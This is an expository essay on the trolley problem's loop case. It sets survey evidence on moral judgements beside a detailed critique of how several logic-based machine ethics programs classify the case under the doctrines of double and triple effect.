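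The null result also calls for some caution. Greene and colleagues put their chance of detecting a small effect, a fifth of a standard deviation, at 97%, but they counted any trend with a p-value below 0.95 as a detection. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the chance with groups of this size is only about 30%. The margin of error on the difference between their two averages is roughly ±0.6 points, or a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. Hauser's gap is about a third of a standard deviation, so the New York and Boston data count against a gap that large but would not rule out one half that size.

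Unlike Hauser and colleagues, Greene and colleagues adjusted for whether people believed the scenario, which is a clear advantage of their design. People may not believe that a man's body would slow a train, and some of Hauser's visitors said so when they explained their answers. That doubt affects Ned's case more than Oscar's, where the buffer is a heavy object and so more believable. After the judgement, Greene and colleagues asked everyone how likely the plan was to work as described or to turn out worse, and adjusted the ratings accordingly. People who expected a worse outcome gave lower ratings.

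### How much pushing adds

*Pushing Moral Buttons* mainly studies what it calls personal force, which an agent applies when his own muscles produce the force that hits the victim. Shoving a man with one's hands or a pole counts, but dropping him through a trapdoor does not. In all the footbridge versions, the man is used as a means. The average rating was about 4.2 when Joe, the agent in these stories, used a pole, and about 5.1 when he stood next to the man and opened a trapdoor with a switch, an effect of 0.40 standard deviations.

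*Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) repeated this experiment as part of a project with 27,502 participants in 45 countries. The trolley stories produced effects of about 0.3 to 0.5 standard deviations in the Western, Southern and Eastern groups of countries. The strictest analysis excluded four fifths of the participants, many of whom already knew the trolley problem, but the results changed little when people who knew the problem were included.

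So when the man is a means in both cases, pushing him lowers approval by about as much as the gap that Hauser's team attributed to his being a means. Personal force seems to make no difference when the harm is only a side effect. Greene and colleagues tested this with a man standing on a narrow bridge between Joe and the switch. If Joe knocks him off as a side effect of running past, people rate the act at about 6.3, which is not significantly different from the loop. If Joe has to push him out of the way to reach the switch, the rating drops to 5.0.

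They also went back to 19 dilemmas from an earlier study, which used a seven-point scale with "permissible" at 4. When the agent used no personal force, the average rating was 3.6 for harms used as a means and 4.3 for harms that were side effects. With personal force, the averages were 2.9 and 4.5. So the distinction between means and side effects seems to influence people even without personal force, but less than with it.

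Greene (2016), in *Solving the Trolley Problem*, concedes that his theory does not explain why people rate the loop as more acceptable than dropping a man through a trapdoor, since both use the man as a means without personal force. He suggests that the loop has structural features more typical of side-effect cases, and he prefers to test with a case that has no loop. Philosophers who have spent years on the loop also disagree about whether the bystander intends the hit. Someone reading the case in a public place may well not register the hit as an intended harm, which would make an effect of intention hard to find in the loop.

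### The loop in 42 countries

The international survey in which support for turning the trolley averaged 72% has no man-in-front case. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues ran the survey on their Moral Machine website, which they had built mainly for dilemmas about self-driving cars, and reported it in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (2020). About 70,000 people answered the switch, loop and footbridge cases. The loop case is described much more explicitly than in Hauser's version, and readers learn that the side track "loops back toward the five people" and that the boxcar will grind to a halt when it hits the one person.

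Participants answered the question "What should the man in blue do?" by choosing between two pictures. This is slightly different from judging whether he may act, because a person who thinks both choices are permissible still has to pick one, and might pick the one that saves more lives.

On average across countries, 81% chose to act in the switch case, 72% in the loop and 51% on the footbridge, and the cases came in that order in every country. Awad and colleagues put the difference between switch and loop at about 0.10 on Cohen's *h*, which compares two proportions. The standard formula is

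$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_1} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_2}$$

and the country averages themselves give 0.21. Either way the difference is small, and the one between loop and footbridge is about twice as large.

The drop from the switch case to the loop is 9 points here, including any effect of the extra track. In Hauser's data the drop from Denise to Ned was 33 points, of which 16 remained after the comparison with Oscar. The samples and questions differ, so one cannot simply subtract one study's figures from the other's. But the penalty for using the man looks a good deal smaller when the text describes the loop plainly and never calls him an object, which gives some support to Greene's complaint about the wording.

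The 72% is probably high for the general public. Of the roughly 20,000 participants who filled in a questionnaire about themselves, three quarters were men and three quarters were under 32. They were also unusually willing to push. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018), a large project that repeated published psychology experiments, gave Hauser's switch and footbridge stories to 6,842 people, of whom only 17% permitted the push and 71% permitted Denise's turn.

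*Many Labs 2* also used Ned's story, with a second set of participants. In Awad and colleagues' summary of the answers by country, people in 11 of 19 countries were significantly more favourable to the switch than to the loop. Six more countries showed a non-significant difference in the same direction, and the other two, with small samples, showed the opposite tendency. Awad and colleagues also cite a survey with random samples of 1,000 people that found the same difference in the United States, Russia and China. The Chinese participants endorsed sacrifice less than the others in all three cases. The ranking of the cases therefore varies much less between countries than the proportion of people who approve of any one of them.

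### What people read just before

In their main comparisons, Hauser and Greene both used loop judgements only from people who had not just judged another case. Judging another case first can change people's answers. Liao, Wiegmann and two others found in *Putting the Trolley in Order* (2011) that people rated turning the trolley in the loop as less permissible right after a pushing case than right after the switch case.

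Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order effects in moral judgment*, noticed in earlier research that the order of cases changes judgements only of acts that people normally accept, and only when the case immediately before is one where they reject the act. Their own experiment largely confirmed this. Reading the footbridge case just before the loop case can therefore make people less tolerant of diverting the trolley onto the loop, but reading the switch case first should not make them more tolerant of the push.

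These researchers found moderate to large order effects in trolley cases, whereas the difference between Ned and Oscar was small to moderate. So the story someone has just read can affect their judgment at least as much as whether the man on the track is a means. Awad and colleagues shuffled their three cases. The footbridge came immediately before the loop in a third of the possible orders, and their 72% is an average over all the orders.

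Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) cite their earlier finding that the order in which familiar dilemmas were presented, including trolley cases, shifted professional philosophers' judgements at least as much as other people's. This weakens the authority of the majority of published philosophers, who would turn the trolley in the loop. Thomson built the loop case by adding track to the switch case, so readers who follow her construction consider the switch case first, and that order favours approval of turning the trolley in the loop.

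### From a percentage to a verdict

Pereira and Saptawijaya's program gives one of two answers, so their test needs a single label for each case. The survey results look like this:

| | Switch | Man-in-front | Loop | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hauser and colleagues, % permitting the act | 89 | 72 | 56 | 11 |
| Awad and colleagues, % choosing to act | 81 | – | 72 | 51 |
| Greene and colleagues, mean rating out of 9 | – | 5.9 | 5.9 | 3.9 |

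If the label is whatever most people say, the loop is permissible in the first two rows. The majority in Hauser's data is small, but the whole confidence interval lies above 50%. Majority opinion is not a very good rule, because on Awad's averages it would barely make the push permissible too, and in Hauser's sample it would make the loop permissible by women's answers and very slightly impermissible by men's.

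"Impermissible" could instead mean that people approve of an act less than they do in a control case. By that rule, the loop is impermissible when compared with man-in-front in Hauser's data, though not in Greene's. Man-in-front would also be impermissible, because its approval rate is 17 points lower than the switch case's, yet Pereira and Saptawijaya label it permissible. A lower approval rate shows that something about the case bothers some people, but not that most people think the act is wrong.

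The labels also don't describe a typical person. Suppose that Hauser's two groups represent the same population, in which 72% would permit Oscar's act and 44% would forbid Ned's. At least 16% of people must then hold both views, because 72 and 44 add up to 116. At most 44% can hold both, because only 44% forbid Ned's act. So even on the data most favourable to the labels, only a minority of people would give both of the verdicts that Pereira and Saptawijaya treat as correct.

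Someone could defend the label "impermissible" as a prediction of double effect. The surveys support that prediction because answers differed between Ned and Oscar, not because a majority judged the turn impermissible. This is a reasonable way for a psychologist to test a hypothesis, since a principle can influence a population without deciding most people's answers. But the label then comes from the doctrine and not from the respondents, so a program that permits the turn departs from double effect while agreeing with 56% of Hauser's visitors.

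## How do event-calculus reasoners classify it?

The event calculus is a logical notation that programs can use to compute what happens after an action, given a starting state. Bob Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced it in 1986, and programmers first used it for databases. It describes the world using events, such as a trolley hitting someone, and fluents, properties that can change over time, such as a person being alive or a trolley being on a given stretch of track. Events start some fluents and end others, and a fluent normally persists until an event ends it.

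Two research groups have built double-effect reasoners on the event calculus, and both report results for the switch and footbridge cases. Neither reports running the loop case, so the verdict here is derived from their published definitions. Both sets of definitions forbid turning the trolley.

### A railway written as facts

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, wanted a program to apply general moral rules to an ethics-free description of the world. They objected to earlier logic programs in which the programmer had already marked each killing as intentional or not.

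The event-calculus model divides the railway into numbered sections. The train starts on main section 0, with five people on main section 4, one person on side section 3 and another on a bridge. The agent can throw the switch, which moves the train to side section 0, or push the person on the bridge onto main section 2. After that, events happen automatically, at most one per time step. If somebody is on the train's section, the train crashes, which kills the people there and takes the train off the track. Otherwise, it runs on to the next section.

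The moral rules depend on two relations between events. *Consequence* follows the chain of things that actually happen: the switch puts the train on side section 0, which lets it run to side section 1, and so on. *Prevents* is harder to define because the prevented event never happens. A program could simulate the story with and without the first event and compare the results, but Berreby and colleagues wanted to avoid this. On their definition, one event prevents another if three things are true:

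1. It ends a fluent from which a possible causal chain leads to the other event.
2. The other event is not missing some further precondition.
3. The other event does not happen.

An event is bad if it ends a right, such as the right to life, and good if it starts one. An act breaks the means condition if any of these descriptions fits it:

- It causes a bad event that causes a good one.
- It causes a bad event that prevents another bad one.
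- It prevents a good event that prevents a bad one.
- It prevents a good event that causes another good one.

As printed, the last two rules can never apply. An event that the act has prevented does not occur, and under the definitions only events that occur can cause or prevent anything. This does not affect the trolley cases, which need only the rule about one bad event preventing another.

Berreby and colleagues consider using an event as a means equivalent to intending it "unless intentions are explicitly modelled", so they use the same four rules for both conditions of the doctrine and have no separate rule about intention.

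The program's printed output for the footbridge case lists the crash on main section 2 as preventing the crash with the five, and the push as impermissible. In the switch case, only throwing the switch prevents the crash with the five, and the program permits it because throwing the switch is not a bad event.

### Adding the loop

To turn the switch case into the loop case, let the side track end at section 4 and add the fact that a train running off its end arrives on main section 4, where the five are standing. The program's rules then give the following:

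1. The agent throws the switch at time 0, and the train reaches the man on side section 3 at time 4.
2. The crash kills him and takes the train off the track. It is a bad event and a consequence of throwing the switch.
3. A possible chain now leads from side section 3, through side section 4, to main section 4. The train's being on main section 4 is a precondition of the crash with the five, so the crash with the man has cut a chain that led to it.
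4. The other precondition, that the five are on main section 4, holds throughout, and the crash with them never happens. The crash with the man therefore prevents it.
5. A bad event that the act caused has prevented another bad event, so the act is impermissible.

In the ordinary switch case, the third step fails because no chain leads from the side track back to the main one. The other facts are the same, so under these rules the verdict depends on the extra track, which Thomson thought could not make a major moral difference.

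The program would also derive that throwing the switch prevents the crash with the five, because the train leaves the main line and the five survive. This resembles Kamm's claim that the turn itself removes the original threat. But the rules only forbid acts, so a single causal route to the rescue through a harm makes the act impermissible, regardless of any other routes.

The program must choose exactly one act, either switching or pushing, and then discards impermissible choices. On the looped track it would discard both and return no answer, because the setup doesn't include doing nothing as an option. If a programmer added doing nothing as an act without effects, it would cause nothing in the program's sense, and the program would permit it, even on Thomson's original layout, where the five shield the one. This matches Thomson's view that someone who does nothing uses nobody.

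Berreby and colleagues leave Kamm's doctrine of triple effect to future work and cite Liao's paper on it and the loop case. Their current rules could not express the doctrine, because it separates means from intention and the rules treat them as the same thing.

### Ned's train slows down

The derivation uses Thomson's mechanism, whereas in Hauser's story about Ned, the man only slows the train, and the five then get off the track. A natural encoding of Hauser's version would have the crash start a new fluent, "the train is slow". This would trigger an escape, which would end the fluent "the five are on main section 4".

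In this version the crash with the man causes the escape, and the escape removes the five. The first crash does not itself prevent the crash with the five, because the only fluent it ends is the man's being alive, and nothing leads from that to the second crash. None of the four rules covers a bad event that causes a neutral event that prevents a bad one, so the program would permit Ned to throw the switch. If the programmer counted safety as a right that the escape starts, the escape would be a good event and the program would forbid the act.

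This looks like an oversight in the rules rather than a considered view about Ned. An easy fix would be to let an event prevent whatever its consequences prevent, though one would also have to relax the limit of one automatic event per step, because the train must keep moving while the five escape. Without this fix, the program forbids Thomson's version of the loop and permits the version most programmers have used, although no philosopher has suggested that the difference between stopping a train and slowing it matters.

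The program would make the opposite error on Oscar's story, the man-in-front case, by forbidding an act that Pereira and Saptawijaya label permissible. With the man on side section 3 and the heavy object on side section 4, the train would stop at the man and never reach the object, because every crash in this railway derails the train, however light the victim. The program would therefore conclude that the man's death saved the five. A separate event for collisions that kill without stopping the train would fix this. Without one, the correct label on the loop is weak evidence that the program can tell a means from a side effect, because it gives the same answer when the man's death is a side effect.

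### Deleting the man

Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Selmer Bringsjord built their reasoner by putting the event calculus inside a larger logic, with operators for what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do. In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, an act complies with the doctrine if it passes four tests:

- **F1.** The act is not forbidden in itself.
- **F2.** Its net utility is above a threshold.
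- **F3.** The agent intends at least one good effect and no bad effect.
- **F4.** No bad effect is a means to a good effect.

They also describe a fifth condition, that the agent would rather not be in this situation at all, but leave it for later work.

The utility test adds up values over time, from just after the act at time *t* to a chosen horizon *H*:

$$\sum_{y=t+1}^{H}\left(\sum_{f\in\alpha_I}\mu(f,y)-\sum_{f\in\alpha_T}\mu(f,y)\right)>\gamma$$

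Here α_I is the set of fluents that the act starts, α_T is the set that it ends, and μ is the value of a fluent at a given moment. In the trolley scenarios, being dead has the value −1, everything else has the value 0, and the threshold γ is 0.5. Two people are in danger and one can die in their place. Strictly speaking, the act does not end the deaths of the two, since they never die, so the sum is positive only if averted deaths count as fluents that the act ends. On that reading, the sum increases by 1 for each moment at which the two are alive but would otherwise have been dead, and the one is dead but would otherwise have been alive.

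The test for means starts from a full description of the world, which implies that one person dies and two others survive. It deletes every formula that mentions the person who dies and computes the story again. If the other two now die, his death was a means to their survival, and if they still live, it was a side effect. The printed formula appears to reverse this, since it keeps the formulae that mention him and deletes the rest, but the explanation in words is clear.

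In the switch case, deleting every formula about the one man leaves the trolley running down an empty side track, and the two survive. On the footbridge, the act is pushing a particular man, so deleting every formula about him also deletes the push, and the trolley kills the two.

The loop case adds the facts that the side track leads back to the two people and that hitting the man stops the trolley. Deleting the man removes the formula that puts him on the track, but the act of switching remains because it mentions only the trolley and the tracks. The trolley then goes round the loop and kills the two people. The man's death is therefore a means, so F4 fails and the act does not comply with the doctrine.

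This is almost exactly Thomson's test for using someone, in which the one person vanishes just before the agent acts. It also handles the man-in-front case correctly, because the heavy object is still there after the man vanishes. However, the programmer must state the object's position independently of the man's. If the only formula locating the object defined its position as behind the man, deleting him would delete the obstacle too, and his death would look like a means.

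The classification depends even more on what counts as the harm. The deletion test removes everything named in the harmful fluent, and in these simulations the fluent is "this man is dead", which names only him. Philosophers worried about closeness might prefer to count the collision as the harm, since it stops the trolley. But "the trolley hits this man" also names the trolley, so the test would delete the trolley too. Nobody would then be in danger, and the collision would not count as a means even in the footbridge case. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that their definition is "far from perfect" and mention a similar difficulty with a bat hitting a window, where the window belongs to both the cause and the effect.

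### What happens to triple effect

*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* describes triple effect as permitting some acts that use harm as a means, provided the agent does not explicitly intend the harm. Its example is Ned's case, the third scenario from Hauser and colleagues. It claims that its formal version of double effect "subsumes" triple effect through the condition about means, and that its simulations are the first computational simulations of triple effect.

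"Subsumes" could mean that F1 to F3 express triple effect and that adding F4 gives the stricter doctrine of double effect. Dropping F4 would then permit turning the trolley in the loop. But Govindarajulu and Bringsjord report that their switch and footbridge scenarios differ only in F4, so dropping it would also permit pushing the man off the bridge, which Kamm's doctrine forbids. If "subsumes" instead means only that every act passing all four tests also satisfies triple effect, F4 stays and turning the trolley in the loop remains forbidden. Kamm devised her doctrine to permit the turn while forbidding the push, and the system does not do this on either reading.

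F3 is supposed to catch bad intentions, but it doesn't reject the push without help from F4, because the agent's intention is derived from a duty to save the two people. The programmer supplies this duty on the grounds that experimenters ask their participants to save them. One of the logic's inference rules then turns the duty into an intention. If the agent knows what situation it is in, believes that it has this duty and does have it, then it intends that the two not die. Nothing in this inference refers to the switch, the bridge or the man, so the agent has the same intention in all three cases and would have it however it went about saving them.

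If F3 included the principle that an agent intends whatever it believes to be a necessary means to its end, it would reject the push. It would also reject the turn in the loop, since the agent knows that the rescue depends on the hit. F3 would then give the same answers as F4 on these cases. Separating the loop from the footbridge would require a more detailed representation of the agent's reasons or plans than either version has.

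The same work contains a preliminary sketch of how to apply the doctrine to a planner, a program that strings together actions to reach a goal. The sketch counts one effect as a means to another if it is a precondition of some action in the plan and a later action brings about the other effect. If a surgeon planned to kill a visitor, remove his organs and transplant them, the visitor's death would count as a means because it is a precondition of removing the organs. But no effect can count as a means in a plan with a single action, since there is no later action. Turning the trolley in the loop is a single action, and so is pushing the man off the footbridge. If the plan contains only the agent's actions, neither hit is a means, which contradicts the deletion test in both cases.

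### A program that does separate them

Dietz Saldanha, Hölldobler and colleagues (2018) report verdicts on the loop in *The Weak Completion Semantics and Equality*. They use the fluent calculus, a notation related to the event calculus, in which an action consumes some fluents and produces others. Like Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, they put two people in danger instead of five.

Their test for double effect is whether the agent would still save the people on the main track by changing the switch if nobody were on the side track. He would in the switch case, so the program permits the change, but he would not in the loop case, so changing the switch there is impermissible under double effect. They report that changing the switch in the loop case is permissible under triple effect, and that throwing the man off the footbridge is impermissible under both doctrines. These are the verdicts Kamm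 wants.

The program bases its verdicts on a distinction between direct and indirect killing. The programmer supplies a fact that classifies throwing the man down as an intentional direct kill, and a default that classifies changing the switch as not one. Dietz Saldanha and colleagues add that one could derive the first classification from the action's description, because the man's death is a direct effect of throwing him down.

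But the footbridge death is a direct effect only because of how they describe the case. In their encoding, throwing the man down immediately produces a dead body that blocks the track, and the trolley has no part in killing him. In the switch and loop cases, the agent only changes the switch, and the trolley kills someone later. The footbridge case could be encoded the same way, as in Berreby's railway, where a push puts a living man on the track and the crash then kills him. With that encoding, the footbridge death would be as indirect as the loop death, and a rule against direct killing would permit both.

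Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022), in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, criticise this kind of shortcut in general terms. They argue that if a programmer makes death a built-in effect of pulling a lever, the encoding causes the program to treat pulling the lever rather like shooting someone. They recommend that the action affect only the trolley's movement, and that a separate account of causation link the action to any deaths. Applying that advice to the footbridge case would remove the feature that lets Dietz Saldanha's program distinguish the footbridge from the loop.

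Directness is also a poor substitute for Kamm's distinction between acting in order that the man be hit and acting because he will be hit. That distinction depends on the agent's reasons, not on how many events come between the act and the death.

### When something else would have stopped the trolley

Later work on action languages, which are formal notations for actions and their effects, has concentrated on causation. In *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics*, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia extended the event calculus so that an agent can generate plans, and studied which causal relations support judgements of responsibility. Sarmiento and colleagues allow several events to happen at once and use the legal scholar Richard Wright's test of causation, under which a condition is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient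 for the result.

Wright's test is meant for cases with more than one sufficient cause. In their example, a loudspeaker factory pollutes a lake enough to leave a village without drinking water, and a few hours later a medicine factory adds the same amount of pollution. The village would have lost its water even if one of the factories had stayed shut, so neither counts as a cause under the but-for test. Wright's test identifies the first factory as the cause, as most people would.

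In the plain loop, the man's body stops the trolley and there is no such backup, so Wright's test should agree with the deletion test. The two tests disagree if the man-in-front case is changed so that the man is heavy enough to stop the trolley by himself, but a boulder behind him would have stopped it anyway. The table gives the programs' verdicts on turning the trolley or, in the footbridge case, pushing the man. The verdicts in italics follow from the definitions, and the researchers report the others.

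| | Switch | Footbridge | Loop | Heavy man, boulder behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berreby and colleagues | permits | forbids | *forbids* | *forbids* |
| Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, F1–F4 | permits | forbids | *forbids* | *permits* |
| Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, without F4 | *permits* | *permits* | *permits* | *permits* |
| Dietz Saldanha and colleagues, double effect | permits | forbids | forbids | *permits* |
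| Dietz Saldanha and colleagues, triple effect | permits | forbids | permits | *permits* |

Berreby's rules forbid diverting the trolley in the boulder case because hitting the man interrupts a possible chain of events leading to the five being hit. Berreby and colleagues say their definition guarantees that the prevented event would otherwise have happened, but the rule tests only that event's own preconditions, not whether something further along the track would have stopped the trolley. The deletion test does check this. Without the man, the trolley hits the boulder and the five survive.

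A program that used Wright's test to identify means would give the same answer as Berreby's rules, since the man and the approaching trolley are together sufficient for the trolley to stop, and the trolley never reaches the boulder. That correctly describes what happened. But an agent who knows about the boulder does not need the man. He would turn the trolley just as readily if only the boulder were on the side track, so it would be odd to accuse him of using the man as a means. A better account of what caused the rescue can therefore give a worse answer about double effect, unless the program also represents what the agent was relying on.

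## How do logic programs classify it?

Neither of the two event-calculus groups reports running the loop case. Pereira and Saptawijaya ran it several years earlier, and their program forbade turning the trolley under double effect but permitted it under triple effect. However, they described the case differently in the two runs, so the program never applied both principles to the same facts.

### Decisions as assumptions

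A logic program consists of facts and if-then rules, from which a solver derives conclusions. Pereira and Saptawijaya add abducibles and integrity constraints. An abducible is a statement that the program may assume without proof. Here, each abducible is a candidate decision, such as throwing the switch. An integrity constraint is a rule whose conclusion is a contradiction, so the solver discards any decision that, together with its consequences, satisfies the rule's conditions.

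The ACORDA system runs on a version of the programming language Prolog and chooses in two stages. It first works out the consequences of every decision and discards those that break a constraint. It then compares the remaining decisions by how many people die. The first stage serves as the means condition in double effect, and the second serves as the proportion condition.

Watching the trolley go by is always an option, so ACORDA has an answer even when the constraint removes every other option. The recorded outcome of watching is that five people die. Outcomes of acting have a different form, which records both the rescue and the killing. Pereira and Saptawijaya explain that watching is an omission with a bad result, whereas acting is done to achieve a goal. Their constraint checks only outcomes of the second form, so letting the five die can never count as killing them intentionally.

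### Two labels and three loops

Under double effect, every rescue in the ACORDA models ends with one of two labels. The label `i_kill` marks an intentional killing, and `ni_kill` marks a rescue without one, including a rescue in which nobody dies. In the loop case, this rule assigns the first label:

`end(save_men,i_kill(N)) <- human(X), slowdown_train(X), kill(N).`

Under one rule, if a human slows the train and N people die, the five survive through the intentional killing of N people, labelled `i_kill`. A matching rule assigns `ni_kill` when an inanimate object slows the train. Two more lines encode the principle itself. One defines an outcome labelled `i_kill` as an intentional killing, and the other is a constraint against intentional killing.

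Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote three variants of the loop. The first has two looping side tracks, with a heavy man called John on the left and a rock on the right. Turning the trolley left would use a human to slow it, so the constraint removes that option. Turning it right kills nobody, which is better than letting five people die, so the program turns it right.

The second variant has a single looping track with either John or a rock on it. The program throws the switch if the rock is there but watches if John is there, which is the situation in Hauser's story about Ned.

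The third variant is the one for triple effect. The looping track either has a man on it already or is empty, and if it is empty the agent may throw the switch and then shove a man onto the track. The labels are new. A rescue by hitting a man who was already there ends in `standing_hitting`, and a rescue by hitting a man whom the agent put there ends in `placing_hitting`. The constraint for triple effect forbids only the second. These are the reported results for all three variants, with the control case and Drop Man:

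| Case | Options left after the constraint | Final choice |
|---|---|---|
| Man on left loop, rock on right | watch; turn right | turn right |
| Single loop, rock on it | watch; turn | turn |
| Single loop, man on it | watch | watch |
| Triple effect, man already on loop | watch; turn | turn |
| Triple effect, loop empty | watch; turn without shoving | watch |
| Man-in-front | watch; turn | turn |
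| Drop Man | watch | watch |

Pereira and Saptawijaya argue that the third variant captures Kamm's distinction between acting because a man will be hit and acting in order that he be hit. ACORDA can inspect a scenario, checking whether something is true in it without making further assumptions. Inspection is enough to find an obstacle that will stop the trolley when the man is already on the track, but when the track is empty, the program must also assume that the agent shoves him onto it. Pereira and Saptawijaya treat the need for this extra act as the sign that the agent acts in order to bring about the harm.

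### The right answer according to whom?

Pereira and Saptawijaya say that an appropriate decision is one that agrees with what most people decide "in adhering to the principle of double effect". This combines two standards, majority judgement and double effect, which can conflict in the loop case. Their table of expected judgements lists turning the trolley as impermissible, but they also report Otsuka's remark that most moral philosophers find it permissible, and they introduce triple effect to explain the philosophers' judgement.

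They also say that their results agree with what most people answered in experiments, but for the loop, that depends on the experiment. In later papers, they motivate triple effect by citing the 56% of Hauser's respondents who said Ned was permitted to throw the switch. The same program can therefore match either expected answer, provided that someone first chooses the principle. The program is a reasonable tool for showing what each principle implies, but its agreement with a verdict label is not independent evidence that the label is correct.

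### Who decides that the killing is intentional?

Berreby and colleagues object that this kind of program "directly embeds the moral requirement into the model of the situation". The programmer writes `i_kill` or `ni_kill` into the description of the case, and the program only applies the moral principle to that label. They point out that the conditions "a human stops the train and someone dies" don't determine whether the killing was intentional, so they could just as well lead to the other label. They add that each new case needs its own program, and that the relation between an action and its consequences is written into the program instead of inferred.

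The first complaint is a little too strong. In five of Pereira and Saptawijaya's six cases (all except the switch case), the same pair of rules assigns the labels, apart from a change between slowing and stopping the train. The killing is intentional only if the thing that stops the train is human. This test for means is crude but general, and it separates the loop from the man-in-front case. In the man-in-front case, the program's facts include a rock on the side track and a man called Jack in front of it. Only the rock slows the train, so Jack's death receives the label `ni_kill`.

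In the first two loop variants, the program includes no fact stating that the side track rejoins the main one. The programmer knows that it does and has chosen rules to suit that track. The switch case uses a separate rule, which gives the label `ni_kill` to any killing that follows from turning the trolley. If the programmer used the loop's rules there instead and put a heavy man on the ordinary spur, the program would classify his death as intentional because a human had slowed the trolley, even though the five would have been safe without him.

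Berreby's objection is strongest against the comparison between double and triple effect. The double-effect rule checks for the label `i_kill`, which never occurs in the third variant, so it would allow even the shove if applied to that variant as printed. The triple-effect rule checks for `placing_hitting`, which never occurs in the footbridge model, so it would allow the push there. Pereira and Saptawijaya say in their text that triple effect forbids the push. It would be easy to change the label, but a programmer who did so would already have decided how the principle applies to the case.

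A slip in the second variant illustrates the same point. Its outcomes contain the term `save(5)`, but the double-effect rule checks for `save_men`. As written, the rule would not match, and the program would turn the trolley onto John. The reported results suggest that the version that produced them did not have this mismatch.

### Asking what would have happened

Pereira and Saptawijaya (2016), in *Modeling morality using logic programming*, still used ACORDA for the trolley cases. They dropped the labels in a different method, which they present in *Agent Morality via Counterfactuals in Logic Programming*. To find out whether a harm is a means, the program asks whether the goal would have failed if the harm had not occurred. It follows three steps that Pereira and Saptawijaya adapted from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, leaving out his probabilities:

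1. **Explain.** Find the assumptions that account for what happened.
2. **Intervene.** Keep those assumptions, but switch off the harm by overriding the rule that produced it.
3. **Predict.** Apply the rules again and see whether the goal still comes about.

The program describes the loop in four statements. The five are saved if the man is hit; the man is hit if he and the trolley are both on the side track; the trolley is on the side track if the agent diverts it; and the man is on the side track. The agent's diverting the trolley is the only explanation for the hit and the rescue. If one then sets the hit to false, nothing else in the program saves the five, so the hit is a means and double effect forbids diverting the trolley.

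This answers much of Berreby's criticism. None of the four statements contains a moral label, and someone who approves of turning the trolley could accept them all. The question also has the same form in every case. Pereira and Saptawijaya use it to distinguish a terror bomber from a tactical bomber. The terror bomber kills civilians to frighten the enemy into ending a war, while the tactical bomber attacks a military target and kills the same number of civilians as a side effect. If the civilians had survived, the terror bombing would not have ended the war, but the tactical bombing would have.

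The complaint that the program states causal relations instead of inferring them still has some force. Unlike Berreby's railway, this program has no track sections, and the programmer writes that the five are saved if the man is hit. If the programmer instead wrote that they are saved if the trolley is on the side track, the program would represent the switch case and permit the turn. Still, two programmers who disagreed about that line could settle the matter by looking at a map of the tracks, which would not help them decide whether to write `i_kill`.

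Like any but-for test, this one is sensitive to backup causes. In Pereira and Saptawijaya's example, lightning starts a forest fire that would not have happened without it. If a barbecue would also have set the forest alight, the fire would have happened anyway. The same reasoning applies when the man heavy enough to stop the trolley has a boulder behind him. If the program's rules have the trolley reach the boulder when it does not hit the man, switching off the hit still leaves the five alive, so the program permits the turn. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's deletion test gives the same answer.

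The deletion test works if the harm is the man's death and fails if it is the collision. The counterfactual program instead works with the collision as the harm, which is what Pereira and Saptawijaya chose. Suppose a programmer adds a rule that the man dies if he is hit, then tests his death instead. Switching off the death leaves the collision in place, and the collision still saves the five, so the death looks like a side effect. The same would happen in the footbridge case. This is the problem of closeness again, and someone has to solve it before either program runs.

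### A question about a push

For triple effect, the program also tests whether the man would have escaped being hit if nobody had pushed him onto the track. In the plain loop, pushing is not among the available acts, so the program can find no explanation for a push. The counterfactual is therefore not valid, and turning the trolley is permissible. In a variant called Loop-Push, the side track is empty until the agent pushes a man onto it. Without the push he would not have been hit, so triple effect forbids the plan.

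Pereira and Saptawijaya describe QUALM, a working prototype of this method, in *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality*. They say their examples are meant to show that counterfactuals can express both doctrines, not to defend either one. Counterfactuals do express both in these two cases, but only because the programmer asks about the push and not about the turn.

The man would not have been hit if the agent had not diverted the trolley. If the programmer tested the diversion this way, the standard that condemns the push would also make the turn impermissible in the plain loop. Pereira and Saptawijaya avoid this result by asking only about an act that puts the man on the track. Kamm treats the turn differently because it removes the threat already facing the five, but the program has no counterpart to this reason. In its rules, diverting the trolley helps the five only by causing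 the hit, which is much closer to Otsuka's description of the case than to Kamm's.

A programmer could add a rule that the turn frees the five from the original threat, and treat this as a goal in its own right. That would bring the program closer to Kamm's view, but the programmer would already have taken her side in the dispute over whether the returning trolley is a new threat, so the program's output could not count as support for it.

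### No direct intentional kill

Dietz Saldanha and colleagues took the switch, footbridge and loop cases from Pereira and Saptawijaya's work. They thought that work lacked a general method and had no connection to a theory of how people reason. Their own program uses the weak completion semantics, a way of interpreting logic programs that researchers had already applied to experiments on human reasoning, including reasoning with syllogisms. In this semantics, a statement that isn't the conclusion of any rule is unknown, whereas in many logic programs it would be false.

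The program simulates each available action until the trolley can do nothing more. One action is preferred to another if fewer people die, unless something abnormal is known about the action. The double-effect test is whether the agent would still save the people if no one were on the side track. To check this, the program runs the simulation again, replacing only the fact that a human is on the side track with the fact that the track is clear. Changing the switch is permissible only if it is the preferred action and nobody dies in this second run.

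These are the verdicts they report. The utilitarian view considers only the number of deaths:

| | Switch | Loop | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double effect | permits | forbids | forbids |
| Triple effect | permits | permits | forbids |
| Utilitarian view | permits | permits | permits |

The two prohibitions in the first row have different sources. In the loop case, changing the switch fails the counterfactual test. In the footbridge case, the program uses the programmer's stated fact that throwing the man down is an intentional direct kill, and does not apply the counterfactual test. This fact makes the action abnormal, so the program no longer ranks it above doing nothing. Berreby's criticism of `i_kill` also applies to this fact.

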